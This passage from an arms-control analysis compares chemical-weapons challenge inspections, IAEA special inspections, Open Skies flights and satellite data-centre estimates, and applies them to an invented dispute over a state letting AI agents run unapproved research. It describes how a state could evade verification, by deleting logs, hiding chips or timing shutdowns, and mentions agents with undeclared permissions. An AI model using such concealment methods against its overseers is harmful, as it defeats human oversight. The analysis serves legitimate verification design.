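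Exercises like these show that the procedure can run and that hosts can protect secrets. They are much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a determined cheat, since the hosts had no forbidden weapons to hide. The workshop participants expected a real violator to refuse entry to any building that held clear proof, because refusing would do less political damage than getting caught. At best, they thought, inspectors might find a pattern of oddities that pointed towards a violation.

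### Why nobody has asked for one

States have often accused each other of breaking the treaty. In 2000 the United States said publicly that Iran held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at Guantanamo Bay, but neither asked for an inspection. Commentators usually give four explanations for not asking: an inspection might find nothing, it might expose intelligence sources, it might provoke retaliation, and easier substitutes exist. Two cases from the spring of 2018 are a reasonable test of these explanations.

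On April 7, 2018, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held Syrian town, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian government sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead, since the intelligence they used to target the missiles was certainly enough to complete a request.

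The other case began in March 2018 in the English city of Salisbury, where someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain invited the OPCW to make a technical assistance visit rather than asking to inspect anything in Russia. The agency's experts took their own samples in Britain and sent them to independent laboratories. The results confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not show who had made or used it.

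Fear of finding nothing plausibly explains why no state requested a challenge inspection in Syria. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017 and had seen nothing that broke the treaty, and another clean report would have helped President Bashar al-Assad. The existing reports were weak evidence of compliance, however. The OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice of the first visit, which Syria then postponed on security grounds. The inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the original notice and did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less warning.

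In May 2026, after Assad's fall and with the new government's help, OPCW inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria (Associated Press, 2026). Syria had declared 26 sites when it joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more. The number of suspected sites makes the fear of failure look more reasonable, because an accuser that had to choose one of them could have found nothing there even though Syria had weapons. Britain would have had a similar problem, because the small amount of poison needed to attack two people can be hidden almost anywhere.

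The need to protect intelligence sources is a weaker explanation for the lack of a challenge inspection in Syria. Tucker suggests that it may have deterred the United States from requesting one in Iran, and anything an accuser tells the Council is likely to leak. Greengarden replies that thousands of phone videos of attacks in Syria were already public. The videos only partly answer the concern, because they show where the gas fell, while a request has to name the place where someone makes or keeps it. But the United States publicly identified one such site anyway when it bombed Barzah. In the Salisbury case, Britain could let the OPCW collect physical evidence on British soil without revealing any intelligence, but to demand access to a Russian laboratory, it would have had to explain why it suspected that one.

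The accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection itself. Greengarden suggests that several states could make the original request together and expects the Council to reject a retaliatory one. This seems too hopeful, because the Council would need 31 votes to stop a Syrian request, just as it would to stop an American one. Even so, the risk of retaliation does not explain much about the Syrian case, because the United States had already held trial inspections at home and could have used managed access to protect its secrets. Britain had more reason to worry. Russia could have demanded an inspection of Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory a few miles from Salisbury, and shifted the dispute to what Britain kept there.

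I think the availability of substitutes best explains why Britain did not request a challenge inspection after the Salisbury poisoning. A technical assistance visit was quick, needed no cooperation from Russia, and answered the question Britain most wanted answered in public, which was what the poison was. In Syria, one substitute was the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014 to look into reported chemical attacks there. It went to Syria within a week of the Douma attack and eventually concluded that the attackers had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine. Neither finding could show whether a government had a hidden stockpile.

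Governments still prefer this route. In November 2026 Ukraine presented a 79-page report from its own investigation that blamed Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in 2024. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 35 countries and the EU welcomed it, while Russia's envoy called a key piece of evidence a fabrication. Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine and was counting on a visit by OPCW experts in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* (Фенин, 2026).

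Some critics blame the OPCW for the lack of challenge inspections. According to a 2018 book review from NDU Press, Busch and Pilat repeatedly fault the agency for not going further and pay too little attention to what its member states want. The reviewer's objection is right, and the treaty makes it stronger. Only a member state can request a challenge inspection, so the agency could not have started one itself.

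### Whether an unused right can still deter

The workshop participants hoped that challenge inspections would discourage cheating even if they rarely caught anyone. They might be right, but the argument depends on four premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

1. *A government that is thinking of cheating expects that somebody might request an inspection.* This was plausible in 1997, but every accusation that passes without a request makes it less so. The OPCW had believed since 2014 that Syria was withholding information, according to a statement by its then head in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, and still no member used its right.
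2. *The inspection would go ahead.* The voting rule supports this premise, but the accused could still keep the gate shut, and the OPCW also needs money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the agency was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million in November 2026, largely because of unpaid American contributions, and planned to pause operational activities in December. An accuser may ask in advance whether the agency is ready to act. That month, it might not have liked the answer.
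3. *The inspectors would find evidence, or a refusal would give the cheat away.* Five days is a long time in which to move things, and private cars can leave without a search. On the other hand, chemicals can be very hard to remove. Investigators found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. This premise is fairly strong for some weapons and weak for others, such as chlorine, which disperses quickly and has many legal uses.
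4. *Exposure would cost the government more than it gained by cheating.* The Council can recommend penalties, but only the UN Security Council can authorise force, and Russia and China used their vetoes there to protect Syria. Assad went on using chemical weapons after joining the treaty, as Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, points out. A government that is fighting for its life may not care much about a bad report from The Hague.

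The main difficulty is that exposure depends on several uncertain steps, whose probabilities multiply. Suppose a government considering cheating sees a 5% chance of a request, an 80% chance that the inspection would then go ahead, and a 50% chance that it would expose the violation. The chance of exposure is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2%, so the harm to the government from exposure would have to be 50 times its gain from cheating for the threat alone to deter it. If the chance of a request were 50%, the harm would have to be only five times the gain. On these invented numbers, making requests normal appears to be the easiest way to strengthen the deterrent. The workshop participants reached the same view from experience and thought that one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy, though they warned that a request without any real foundation could do as much harm as making no requests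 at all.

The right to request a challenge inspection may have deterred some governments from cheating even though it did not deter Syria, but nobody can count them. It may also force a cheat to spend money on concealment and let fewer people know about the program. I suspect the effect is real but small, and that a new agreement should not rely on it unless its members intend to use the right from the start.

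### State A requests an inspection

In the invented case, State A could demand an inspection of State B's laboratory under similar rules, and the inspectors would use the three rewritten statements to decide what to check. Stopping the inspection would take 31 of the council's 41 votes. B could keep the inspectors outside for up to 120 hours after learning the location (12 hours of notice and 108 after they landed), and they would then have 84 hours inside, so the visit could end eight and a half days after the notice. The 100,000 chips would still be there, but while the inspectors photographed lorries at the gate, B could alter or delete the records of what the agents had been doing over a network. Managed access would also let B log off the computers that the inspectors most needed to read. B would still have to make a reasonable effort to settle the allegation in some other way, but none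 of the examples in Part X would work for research logs. A also has no easy substitute like the one Britain used, because there is no poison to collect on A's own soil and B holds nearly all the evidence. An AI agreement could adopt the right to demand an inspection and the voting rule almost unchanged, but it would need a new rule obliging B to preserve its records from the moment the notice arrived.

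## Special inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use, as they promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it finds discrepancies in a country's account of its material, it can request extra access through a special inspection, without waiting for another state to make an accusation. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the agency, counts only two attempts, the first at Romania's request and the second refused by North Korea.

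### What the agency may ask for

Each country signs its own safeguards agreement, based on a model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The country declares all its nuclear material, reports changes every month and keeps its records for at least five years. In routine inspections, the agency's staff visit agreed points in each facility and compare the records with the material present.

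Paragraph 73 of the model allows a special inspection if the country has itself reported something unusual, such as a possible loss of material. It also allows one if the agency considers the country's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, "not adequate" for the agency to do its job. An inspection counts as special if it goes beyond the routine amount of inspecting, beyond the usual places and records, or both.

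Under paragraph 77, the agency and the country must then consult at once, and the agency gets the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, either side can go to arbitration, but choosing the three arbitrators could alone take more than 60 days. Without waiting for arbitration, the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries, can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the country to grant it without delay. The Board can report the country to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot rule out a diversion of material to weapons.

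It was once less clear that the IAEA could carry out special inspections at places a country had never declared. After inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board confirmed that the agency could inspect such places, according to the record of its 1992 General Conference.

| | Challenge inspection (chemical weapons) | Special inspection (nuclear) |
|---|---|---|
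| Who raises the doubt | Another member state | The agency |
| Who decides | It goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it | The agency asks, and the Board can turn the request into an urgent demand |
| Evidence needed | A description of the suspected breach and the information behind it | The agency's judgement that the country's information is inadequate |
| Time limit for entry | 108 hours after the inspectors land | None |
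| If the country refuses | The inspectors report it, and the council judges | The Board can find a breach and tell the Security Council |

The nuclear rule makes an inspection easier to justify, because the agency does not have to allege a violation. But it is much weaker at securing access, because a country can consult for weeks without formally refusing.

### Romania asked to be inspected

In 1992 Romania's post-communist government discovered that the old regime had secretly experimented with reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The government reported this to the agency on April 29 and asked for a special inspection. According to the IAEA's account to the UN, the Director General had told the Board by June 17 that the experiments took place in December 1985 and produced about 100 milligrams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

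The agency got its answer in Romania in seven weeks, but the people who had hidden the experiments were no longer in charge. The case is therefore poor evidence of how special inspections work against a government that is trying to hide something.

### North Korea refused

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on April 10, 1992, and the country sent the agency its first inventory on May 4. It declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. This separation, called reprocessing, also leaves radioactive waste. The mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter versions of the same element) in both the plutonium and the waste depends on the history of the fuel, so samples of the two should have indicated the same history.

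By July the plutonium and the waste plainly did not match. The mismatch pointed to both undeclared plutonium and waste that North Korea had not shown to anyone. The agency's analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several operations, not one. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then the Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that don't match. The agency could not tell from its analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

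The waste was easier to look for than the plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A third party had given the agency information about possible waste sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. Two officials visited one of them in September and saw what looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Satellite pictures from the time of its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed that somebody had recently covered a second site with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees.

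The agency first asked North Korea for an informal visit, which it thought the country would find less dramatic than a special inspection. After more than two months of meetings and cables, it still had no access. It formally requested a special inspection in February 1993, and the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records what followed.

| Date in 1993 | Days since request | Event |
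|---|---|---|
| February 9 | 0 | The agency requests a special inspection of the two sites |
| February 15 | 6 | North Korea offers more talks but no access |
| February 25 | 16 | The Board, having seen the satellite pictures in closed session, calls access "essential and urgent" |
| March 10 | 29 | North Korea cites a US-South Korean military exercise and declines to consider receiving inspectors |
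| March 12 | 31 | North Korea gives notice that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| April 1 | 51 | The Board finds North Korea in breach and decides to report it to the Security Council |

North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the agency had used a third party's information. In its withdrawal statement, it named the United States as the source, called the intelligence fabricated, and predicted that opening one military site would lead to demands for another. Blix replied that a country could not exempt a site by calling it military. The agency offered to protect legitimate secrets at the sites, as long as its inspectors could still take samples.

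The routine system worked well here, exposing a false or incomplete declaration within about two months. Inspectors then did not gain entry for the special inspection.

### Syria, where the agency never tried

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria that looked like a secret nuclear reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, on June 23, 2008, and take environmental samples, according to the IAEA (2010). The samples contained particles of man-made uranium. Syria said the particles must have come from the Israeli bombs and refused a second visit. Yukiya Amano, who became Director General in 2009, thought that explanation possible but "highly unlikely", according to The National's *Syria rejects atomic watchdog's inspection request*.

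Three experts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2009) argued that voluntary requests had failed and that the agency should demand a special inspection. Amano later hinted at one, but the agency never requested it.

Several reasons may explain why the agency did not demand a special inspection in Syria. Middle East Transparent described such inspections as a tool for extreme cases that in practice needed the Board's approval. The IAEA reported that Syria said it had disposed of the debris, so there might have been little left to sample. By 2011, according to Nuclear Engineering International, Amano thought the agency had enough information to reach a conclusion without Syria's help. The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and in June 2011 the Board voted to find Syria in breach (IAEA (2024)). The North Korean case may also have discouraged the agency, since North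 Korea announced it was leaving the treaty after a formal demand, though none of these sources gives that as a reason.

The agency seems to have been right about the building, but it did not find all of the uranium. On July 17, 2026, the government that succeeded Bashar al-Assad declared nuclear material at a location the agency had not known about. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) describes several tonnes of yellowcake (concentrated uranium ore) and debris from the reactor project. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, visited in August, when Syria was also excavating at Dair Alzour. A special inspection 15 years earlier might also have missed the uranium, because the agency would have had to name the right place.

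### Complementary access, a quieter tool

The Additional Protocol now gives the agency a less dramatic way than a special inspection to look beyond the usual places. The protocol is a supplement to the safeguards agreement that countries can choose to accept. A country that accepts it declares more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors "complementary access". The agency normally has to give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if its inspectors are already at the same site.

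This access gives the agency much of what Blix wanted from an informal visit to North Korea, but with the country's agreement in advance. The agency can use it to look for undeclared material without a Board meeting or any suggestion that the country has cheated. But it cannot routinely go everywhere. The protocol's text, in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically" and requires it to choose locations selectively.

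The Additional Protocol's weakness is that a country can choose not to join it. Syria had only a comprehensive safeguards agreement when the agency was investigating Dair Alzour. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and ended its voluntary application of it in February 2021. For countries like these, a special inspection remains one of the few ways the agency can ask about an undeclared site.

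### Iran, where even ordinary access has stopped

Rauf (2025) recounts in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that on June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in breach for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined on June 22, and the agency withdrew its inspectors.

Inspectors later regained some of their access. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 Iran had let them into every declared facility that the strikes had missed, except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but into none that the strikes had hit. The United States and Israel then attacked again on February 28. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors saw only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear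 power plant in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

The agency still cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade, which it is supposed to check every month. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the war. Iran says it cannot resume normal inspections under threat of attack. Its ambassador told the Board that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

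It is unclear whether the agency has considered a special inspection. Its public demands rely on Iran's existing duties, such as reporting any possible loss of nuclear material without delay and admitting inspectors to declared sites. The grounds for a special inspection seem to exist, since the agency says it cannot do its job with the information it has. But a special inspection would entitle the agency to more access than usual, and Iran is already refusing normal access. A request might strengthen the legal record, but it probably would not get inspectors into a tunnel at Isfahan.

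### Whether an agency's request is less political

Supporters of this kind of inspection can argue that governments should find an agency's requests easier to accept because the agency is not trying to embarrass a rival. The North Korean case challenges that argument, because the agency was using intelligence from one state.

The agency's own inspectors had taken the samples that revealed the mismatch, so it would have known that North Korea's account was wrong even without the satellite pictures, which showed where to look. North Korea could call the pictures an American invention, but it had a much harder time explaining the results from its own plutonium. The Board adopted the February resolution without a vote, which suggests that the evidence at least satisfied governments that had no quarrel with North Korea.

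But it did not satisfy North Korea, and a state that supplies intelligence still chooses whose secrets to reveal. In 2018 Israeli spies took documents from an Iranian nuclear archive. The documents eventually led inspectors to a warehouse where they found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain (Schiff 2026, *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline*). The particles are good evidence regardless of who supplied the tip, but nobody was supplying equivalent tips about Israel, which has never joined the treaty. States can also withhold information. In 2010 the agency was still waiting for information from Israel that might have helped it in Syria.

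Accused countries also worry about the agency passing their information to other states. Iran says the agency would give Iranian secrets to the states that attacked it, according to The Jerusalem Post. The model agreement forbids the agency to share what it learns with other states, apart from limited reporting to the Board, but that rule may do little to reassure a country that has just been bombed.

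The case for a special inspection is strongest when the agency has found a discrepancy in its own measurements before a rival of the inspected state tells it where to look. If the tip comes first, the agency's request is hard to distinguish from the rival's accusation until inspectors have evidence of their own.

### What an AI agency would need to know already

Suppose that, in the invented case, an AI agency exists and State A takes its evidence there instead of accusing State B in public. This may let A protect its source and avoid a retaliatory request. But unless the agency has its own reason to doubt B, it is only passing on A's accusation.

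The agency would need at least two records of the same activity to notice a mismatch on its own, and B would have to find them hard to falsify consistently. Four routine declarations might be enough.

| B declares | The agency compares it with | A mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The number and location of its chips, updated monthly | Sales records and counts on site | Hidden chips |
| Chip-hours spent on training, experiments and customers, and chip-hours idle | Electricity meters | Undeclared work |
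| The number and size of research jobs, and who approved each | Staff numbers, and copies of the logs that B sends as jobs start | Approvals that no person really gave |
| Who or what can start a large training run | Tests during routine visits | Agents with permissions that B denies |

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose B declares that 30% of its 100,000 chips stood idle for the six weeks. If a busy chip and its cooling draw 1.2 kilowatts and an idle one draws 0.3, the site should have used 93 megawatts on average. If the meters show 115 megawatts, about 94% of the chips were busy, and B has left roughly 25 million chip-hours out of its declaration.

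The second calculation bears more directly on the dispute. If agents' research jobs occupied 80,000 chips for six weeks, they used about 80 million chip-hours. At 40 chip-hours per experiment, that is 2 million experiments. Each of 500 researchers working 30 days would have had to choose about 130 a day, or one every three or four minutes, so B could not plausibly claim that people picked each one. At 4,000 chip-hours per experiment, each would have had to choose only one or two a day, which is quite possible. The agency therefore needs to know the number of jobs as well as the total computing.

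B could still lie in all four declarations, and forging a log is easier than hiding 200 cubic metres of waste. Writing about Iran, Schiff argues that even an imperfect declaration is worth having, because it gives inspectors something to check later discoveries against and makes concealment harder. This only helps if B has been filing declarations since well before the dispute. In North Korea, the agency took about two months to find the mismatch and another 51 days to get from a formal request to a finding, and it still had not seen the sites. State A thinks it has weeks, so an AI agency's requests would need a fixed deadline for entry, like the 108 hours in the chemical weapons treaty.

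## Open Skies flights and other ways of looking from outside

Inspectors have to know where to go. In North Korea, the IAEA used satellite images to work out which two sites to ask for, and State A will face the same problem if State B has moved its agents into an undeclared building. A can search from space without B's permission, but it may not want to publish images from its spy satellites. The alternative is a cooperative overflight, in which an observing state flies an agreed aircraft with agreed sensors over another state's territory. The host's officers sit on board, and every member of the agreement can have the images.

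The main example is the Open Skies Treaty, which countries from North America to Russia signed in 1992. It took effect in January 2002 and at one time had 34 members. Its members have made more than 1,500 flights, according to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. Flights are probably more common because requesting one doesn't accuse anyone. Each member has a yearly allowance of flights and uses it routinely.

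### A mission, step by step

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) sets how many flights each member must accept in a year: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and two for Portugal. A member may make no more flights than it has to accept, and may use at most half of its own allowance on any one country.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 72 hours before arrival | The observing state notifies the host and all the other members |
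| On reaching the airfield | The observers hand over a mission plan, which reveals the route |
| Within 4 hours of that | The host accepts the plan or proposes changes |
| 8 hours after the plan | If the two still disagree, the observers may go home without using up a flight |
| 24 hours after the plan | Earliest take-off, unless both sides agree otherwise |
| 96 hours after arrival | The flight must be over |

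The route may cover any point in the host country. The host can propose changes for bad weather, airfield problems or a plan that breaks the rules, but it cannot declare a place off limits. It may insist on supplying the aircraft. If it doesn't, it may put two monitors on board, plus one for each sensor station.

The treaty deliberately limits the sensors. Cameras may resolve nothing smaller than 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar three metres, and the treaty bans equipment for intercepting signals. *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (Richter, 2020) says a 30-centimetre image is sharp enough to tell a battle tank from other armoured vehicles.

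A fast mission could finish four or five days after the notice. The pictures may take longer, because the treaty allows the observing state ten days to develop film after its aircraft leaves, although digital cameras should shorten the wait.

The Trump administration argued in 2020 that American satellites took better pictures than Open Skies flights. Richter replies that both sides collect the treaty's images together, so neither can call them fake, and that most members have no spy satellites. Aircraft can also fly below cloud. These are good arguments for shared evidence, though commercial satellites have weakened the one about spy satellites. By 2020 the best commercial satellites already matched the treaty's 30-centimetre resolution.

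### Ukraine in 2014

The treaty had its hardest test after Russia occupied Crimea and massed troops near Ukraine's border. A Russian deputy defence minister disputed that thousands of troops were there. Brookings' *The Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty and the Ukraine Crisis* records that Sweden flew over Ukraine on March 13 and the United States on March 14, both with Ukraine's consent and outside the quotas. Ukraine applied on March 11 for a special flight over Russia, and its team was due at an airfield near Moscow on March 20, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian inspection mission to arrive at Russia's Kubinka airfield on Thursday* (2014). Between March and July, Western states made 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine.

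Casey and Holecek (2014), in *Czech and American soldiers monitor the Russia-Ukraine border*, describe one of these missions. In late April an American aircraft with six Russians on board made two six-hour flights along the border, covering about 5,000 kilometres in total. It stayed at least three kilometres up so that its cameras would not capture more detail than the resolution limit allowed.

An earlier attempt that month had failed, and the two sides disagreed about why. In TASS's *US stance on Open Skies Treaty non-constructive* (2014), Russia's foreign ministry says the American and Czech team never turned up. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Flying Blind*, American officials, apparently speaking of the same flight, say Russia cancelled it. The flights along the border stopped after a civilian airliner was shot down over the area in July. In June 2015, a senior American official said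 the United States had been unable to fly there since, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties Closing Skies*.

The flights gave states without satellites their own view of the Russian build-up. NATO also released commercial satellite images of Russian artillery near the border, and *Ukraine Crisis Has Triggered Unprecedented Spying From the Sky* (Koren, 2014) includes one of them. But an army on exercise can look much like an army about to attack, and photographs could not show whether Russia planned to attack.

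### Restricted areas and two withdrawals

Most disputes under the treaty were about places that a host did not want others to see. In 2014 a Polish flight spent several hours over Kaliningrad, a small and heavily armed piece of Russia between Poland and Lithuania, keeping other traffic out of the local airspace. Russia then limited flights there to 500 kilometres. The United States responded by limiting flights over Hawaii and Alaska. Richter thinks observers could still see enough under the Kaliningrad limit, but points out that no country may change the treaty's rules alone.

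Another dispute stopped all regular flights in 2018. Russia had recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia as independent states, and from 2010 it kept observers ten kilometres away from its border with them, citing the treaty's rule for borders with non-members. Georgia banned Russian flights in 2012. The commission that shares out the quotas works by consensus, and because of this dispute it could not agree on them for 2018. Under the treaty, the previous year's quotas should carry over when members cannot agree about a particular state, but the regular flights still did not take place.

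The refusal most relevant to breakthrough claims came in September 2019, when Russia rejected part of an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise in Siberia. Davis reports that Russia cited flight safety and offered another slot, which the United States turned down. Whether or not the safety concern was real, the observers missed the activity they most wanted to see.

The United States left the treaty on November 22, 2020, citing Russian violations. According to SIPRI, Russia then wanted the remaining members to promise not to pass images of its territory to the Americans. Russia left on December 18, 2021 (The Barents Observer, *Russia leaves Open Skies Treaty, but on-ground arms inspections continue*, 2021). Sharing images with every member makes the images more credible, but it also gives a host country a reason to leave if a rival withdraws and the rival's allies stay.

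### Forty-eight hours to explain

The Vienna Document is a set of military transparency rules that 57 states in Europe, North America and Central Asia have agreed to. It includes a simpler tool. A state worried about unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the first state can call a meeting.

Ukraine used this rule on February 11, 2022, when Russian troops had again gathered near its border. Two days later its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that Russia had not answered and asked for a meeting with Russia and the other members within 48 hours. Russia invaded on February 24.

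The rule produced a dated refusal within two days, though it could not force Russia to reply and did not prevent the war. A state may refuse out of pride, so silence alone proves little, but it is a reason to escalate at once. In the invented case, B would probably answer within the deadline that its agents only write code. That written answer would still be useful, because inspectors could later compare it with the logs.

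The Vienna Document also allows ground inspections, but the quota for Russia ran out in 2014. Other states may inspect Russia three times a year in total, and Latvia and Switzerland had already used two visits on an earlier Russian exercise elsewhere. That left one for the build-up near Ukraine. An AI agreement with yearly quotas should reserve some visits for emergencies.

### Estimating a data centre from a picture

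Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts use this. They look for a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. They then count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. The basic formula is

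IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing by the power each chip needs gives a rough number of chips.

At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. But based on product specifications alone, the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate. In checks against other evidence, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, and Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, it had tuned the model on some of the same evidence, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger. When the analysts mistook one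 type of cooling for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

These margins are narrow enough to catch a gross exaggeration. In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI had a new site that he called the first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. If that estimate were too low by a factor of two, the site would still have only 700 megawatts of cooling.

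Finding a site is a separate problem from measuring it. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on large sites, mostly American ones, and relies partly on news and building permits, which a secretive state would not publish. Governments with spy satellites can presumably find more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check.

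A state might also hide its chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that thermal cameras would probably miss a working underwater site unless the water was shallow and calm. The main obstacle to running such a site is repairs. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, and at that rate a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about twice an hour. Laying the power cables would also take specialised ships, which others can track. Teague and colleagues think that a cheat would more likely build underground or disguise a data centre as another kind of industrial plant.

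### What the heat does not show

Infrared images may reveal whether a site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that busy chips and their cooling could keep a building within a narrow range of temperatures all day. But chips give off similar heat whether they are answering customers' questions or testing a new training method. Automated research has no known signal of its own, unlike an underground nuclear explosion, which distant seismometers can detect.

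Even the user of a site can be hard to identify. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips, but it labels the listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". If analysts cannot be sure which team is using the chips, they are very unlikely to be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent chose the experiments.

A data centre's pattern of use over time could be a useful hint, but it would at best separate research from customer service. A centre that serves customers should be less busy at night, while a long training run should draw steadier power. However, B could serve customers in several time zones or fill the quiet hours with research.

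*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite and aerial images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as devices inside data centres and interviews with staff. It also warns that the wider effects of AI could take longer to show if a developer uses it only internally, for instance for AI research, as A says B is doing.

### State A looks at State B

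Outside observation is relevant to only the first of the three checkable statements, that agents' research jobs used an average of 80,000 of B's 100,000 chips for six weeks. Suppose again that a busy chip and its cooling draw 1.2 kilowatts and an idle one 0.3. With 80,000 chips busy, the site draws 102 megawatts. Suppose also that A can measure this from outside to within a factor of 1.4. That is generous, because Epoch AI's figure is for a site's capacity, not its use on a given day. A reading of 102 megawatts would then fit anything from about 48,000 busy chips to all 100,000, so it could not confirm the statement. It also would not show that the jobs were research or that agents had launched them.

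A very low reading from an overflight would count against the statement, but only for the moment of the reading and not for the previous six weeks. B would also know the route at least 24 hours ahead. If it switched off every chip for six hours, it would lose 600,000 chip-hours, or about 0.6% of what it used in the six weeks. Repeated satellite images would make such deception harder, and old ones might cover the period in dispute.

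The other two statements, about who chose the experiments and what the agents have permission to do, are out of reach.

Overhead images are much better for finding out whether B has a large undeclared data centre. The IAEA already uses outside tips to look for undeclared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the agency's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones.

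An AI agency could keep its own list of sites above 10 megawatts and compare it with B's declarations every month. If B hadn't declared a site on the list, the agency could ask about it before anybody made an accusation, and would have an address to put in a request for inspection. B could try to stay off the list by spreading 100,000 chips over 20 buildings of 5,000 each. That would be awkward for a single large training run but fairly easy for agents that run many small experiments, so the list would work least well against the kind of research A fears.

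After a request, satellites could also watch the named site until the inspectors got in, and might catch B loading racks of chips onto lorries.

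## Neutral technical bodies: who measures and who judges

Somebody has to interpret the evidence that inspections, satellites and overflights produce. If State A does it, State B will call the result biased, and A will think the same of anything B reports about itself. A neutral technical body that neither state controls could avoid this problem.

A neutral technical body might do any of three jobs. It could collect data, such as recordings of a tremor or copies of a laboratory's logs. It could interpret the data by working out what most likely produced it. It could also rule on compliance by deciding whether what happened broke the agreement.

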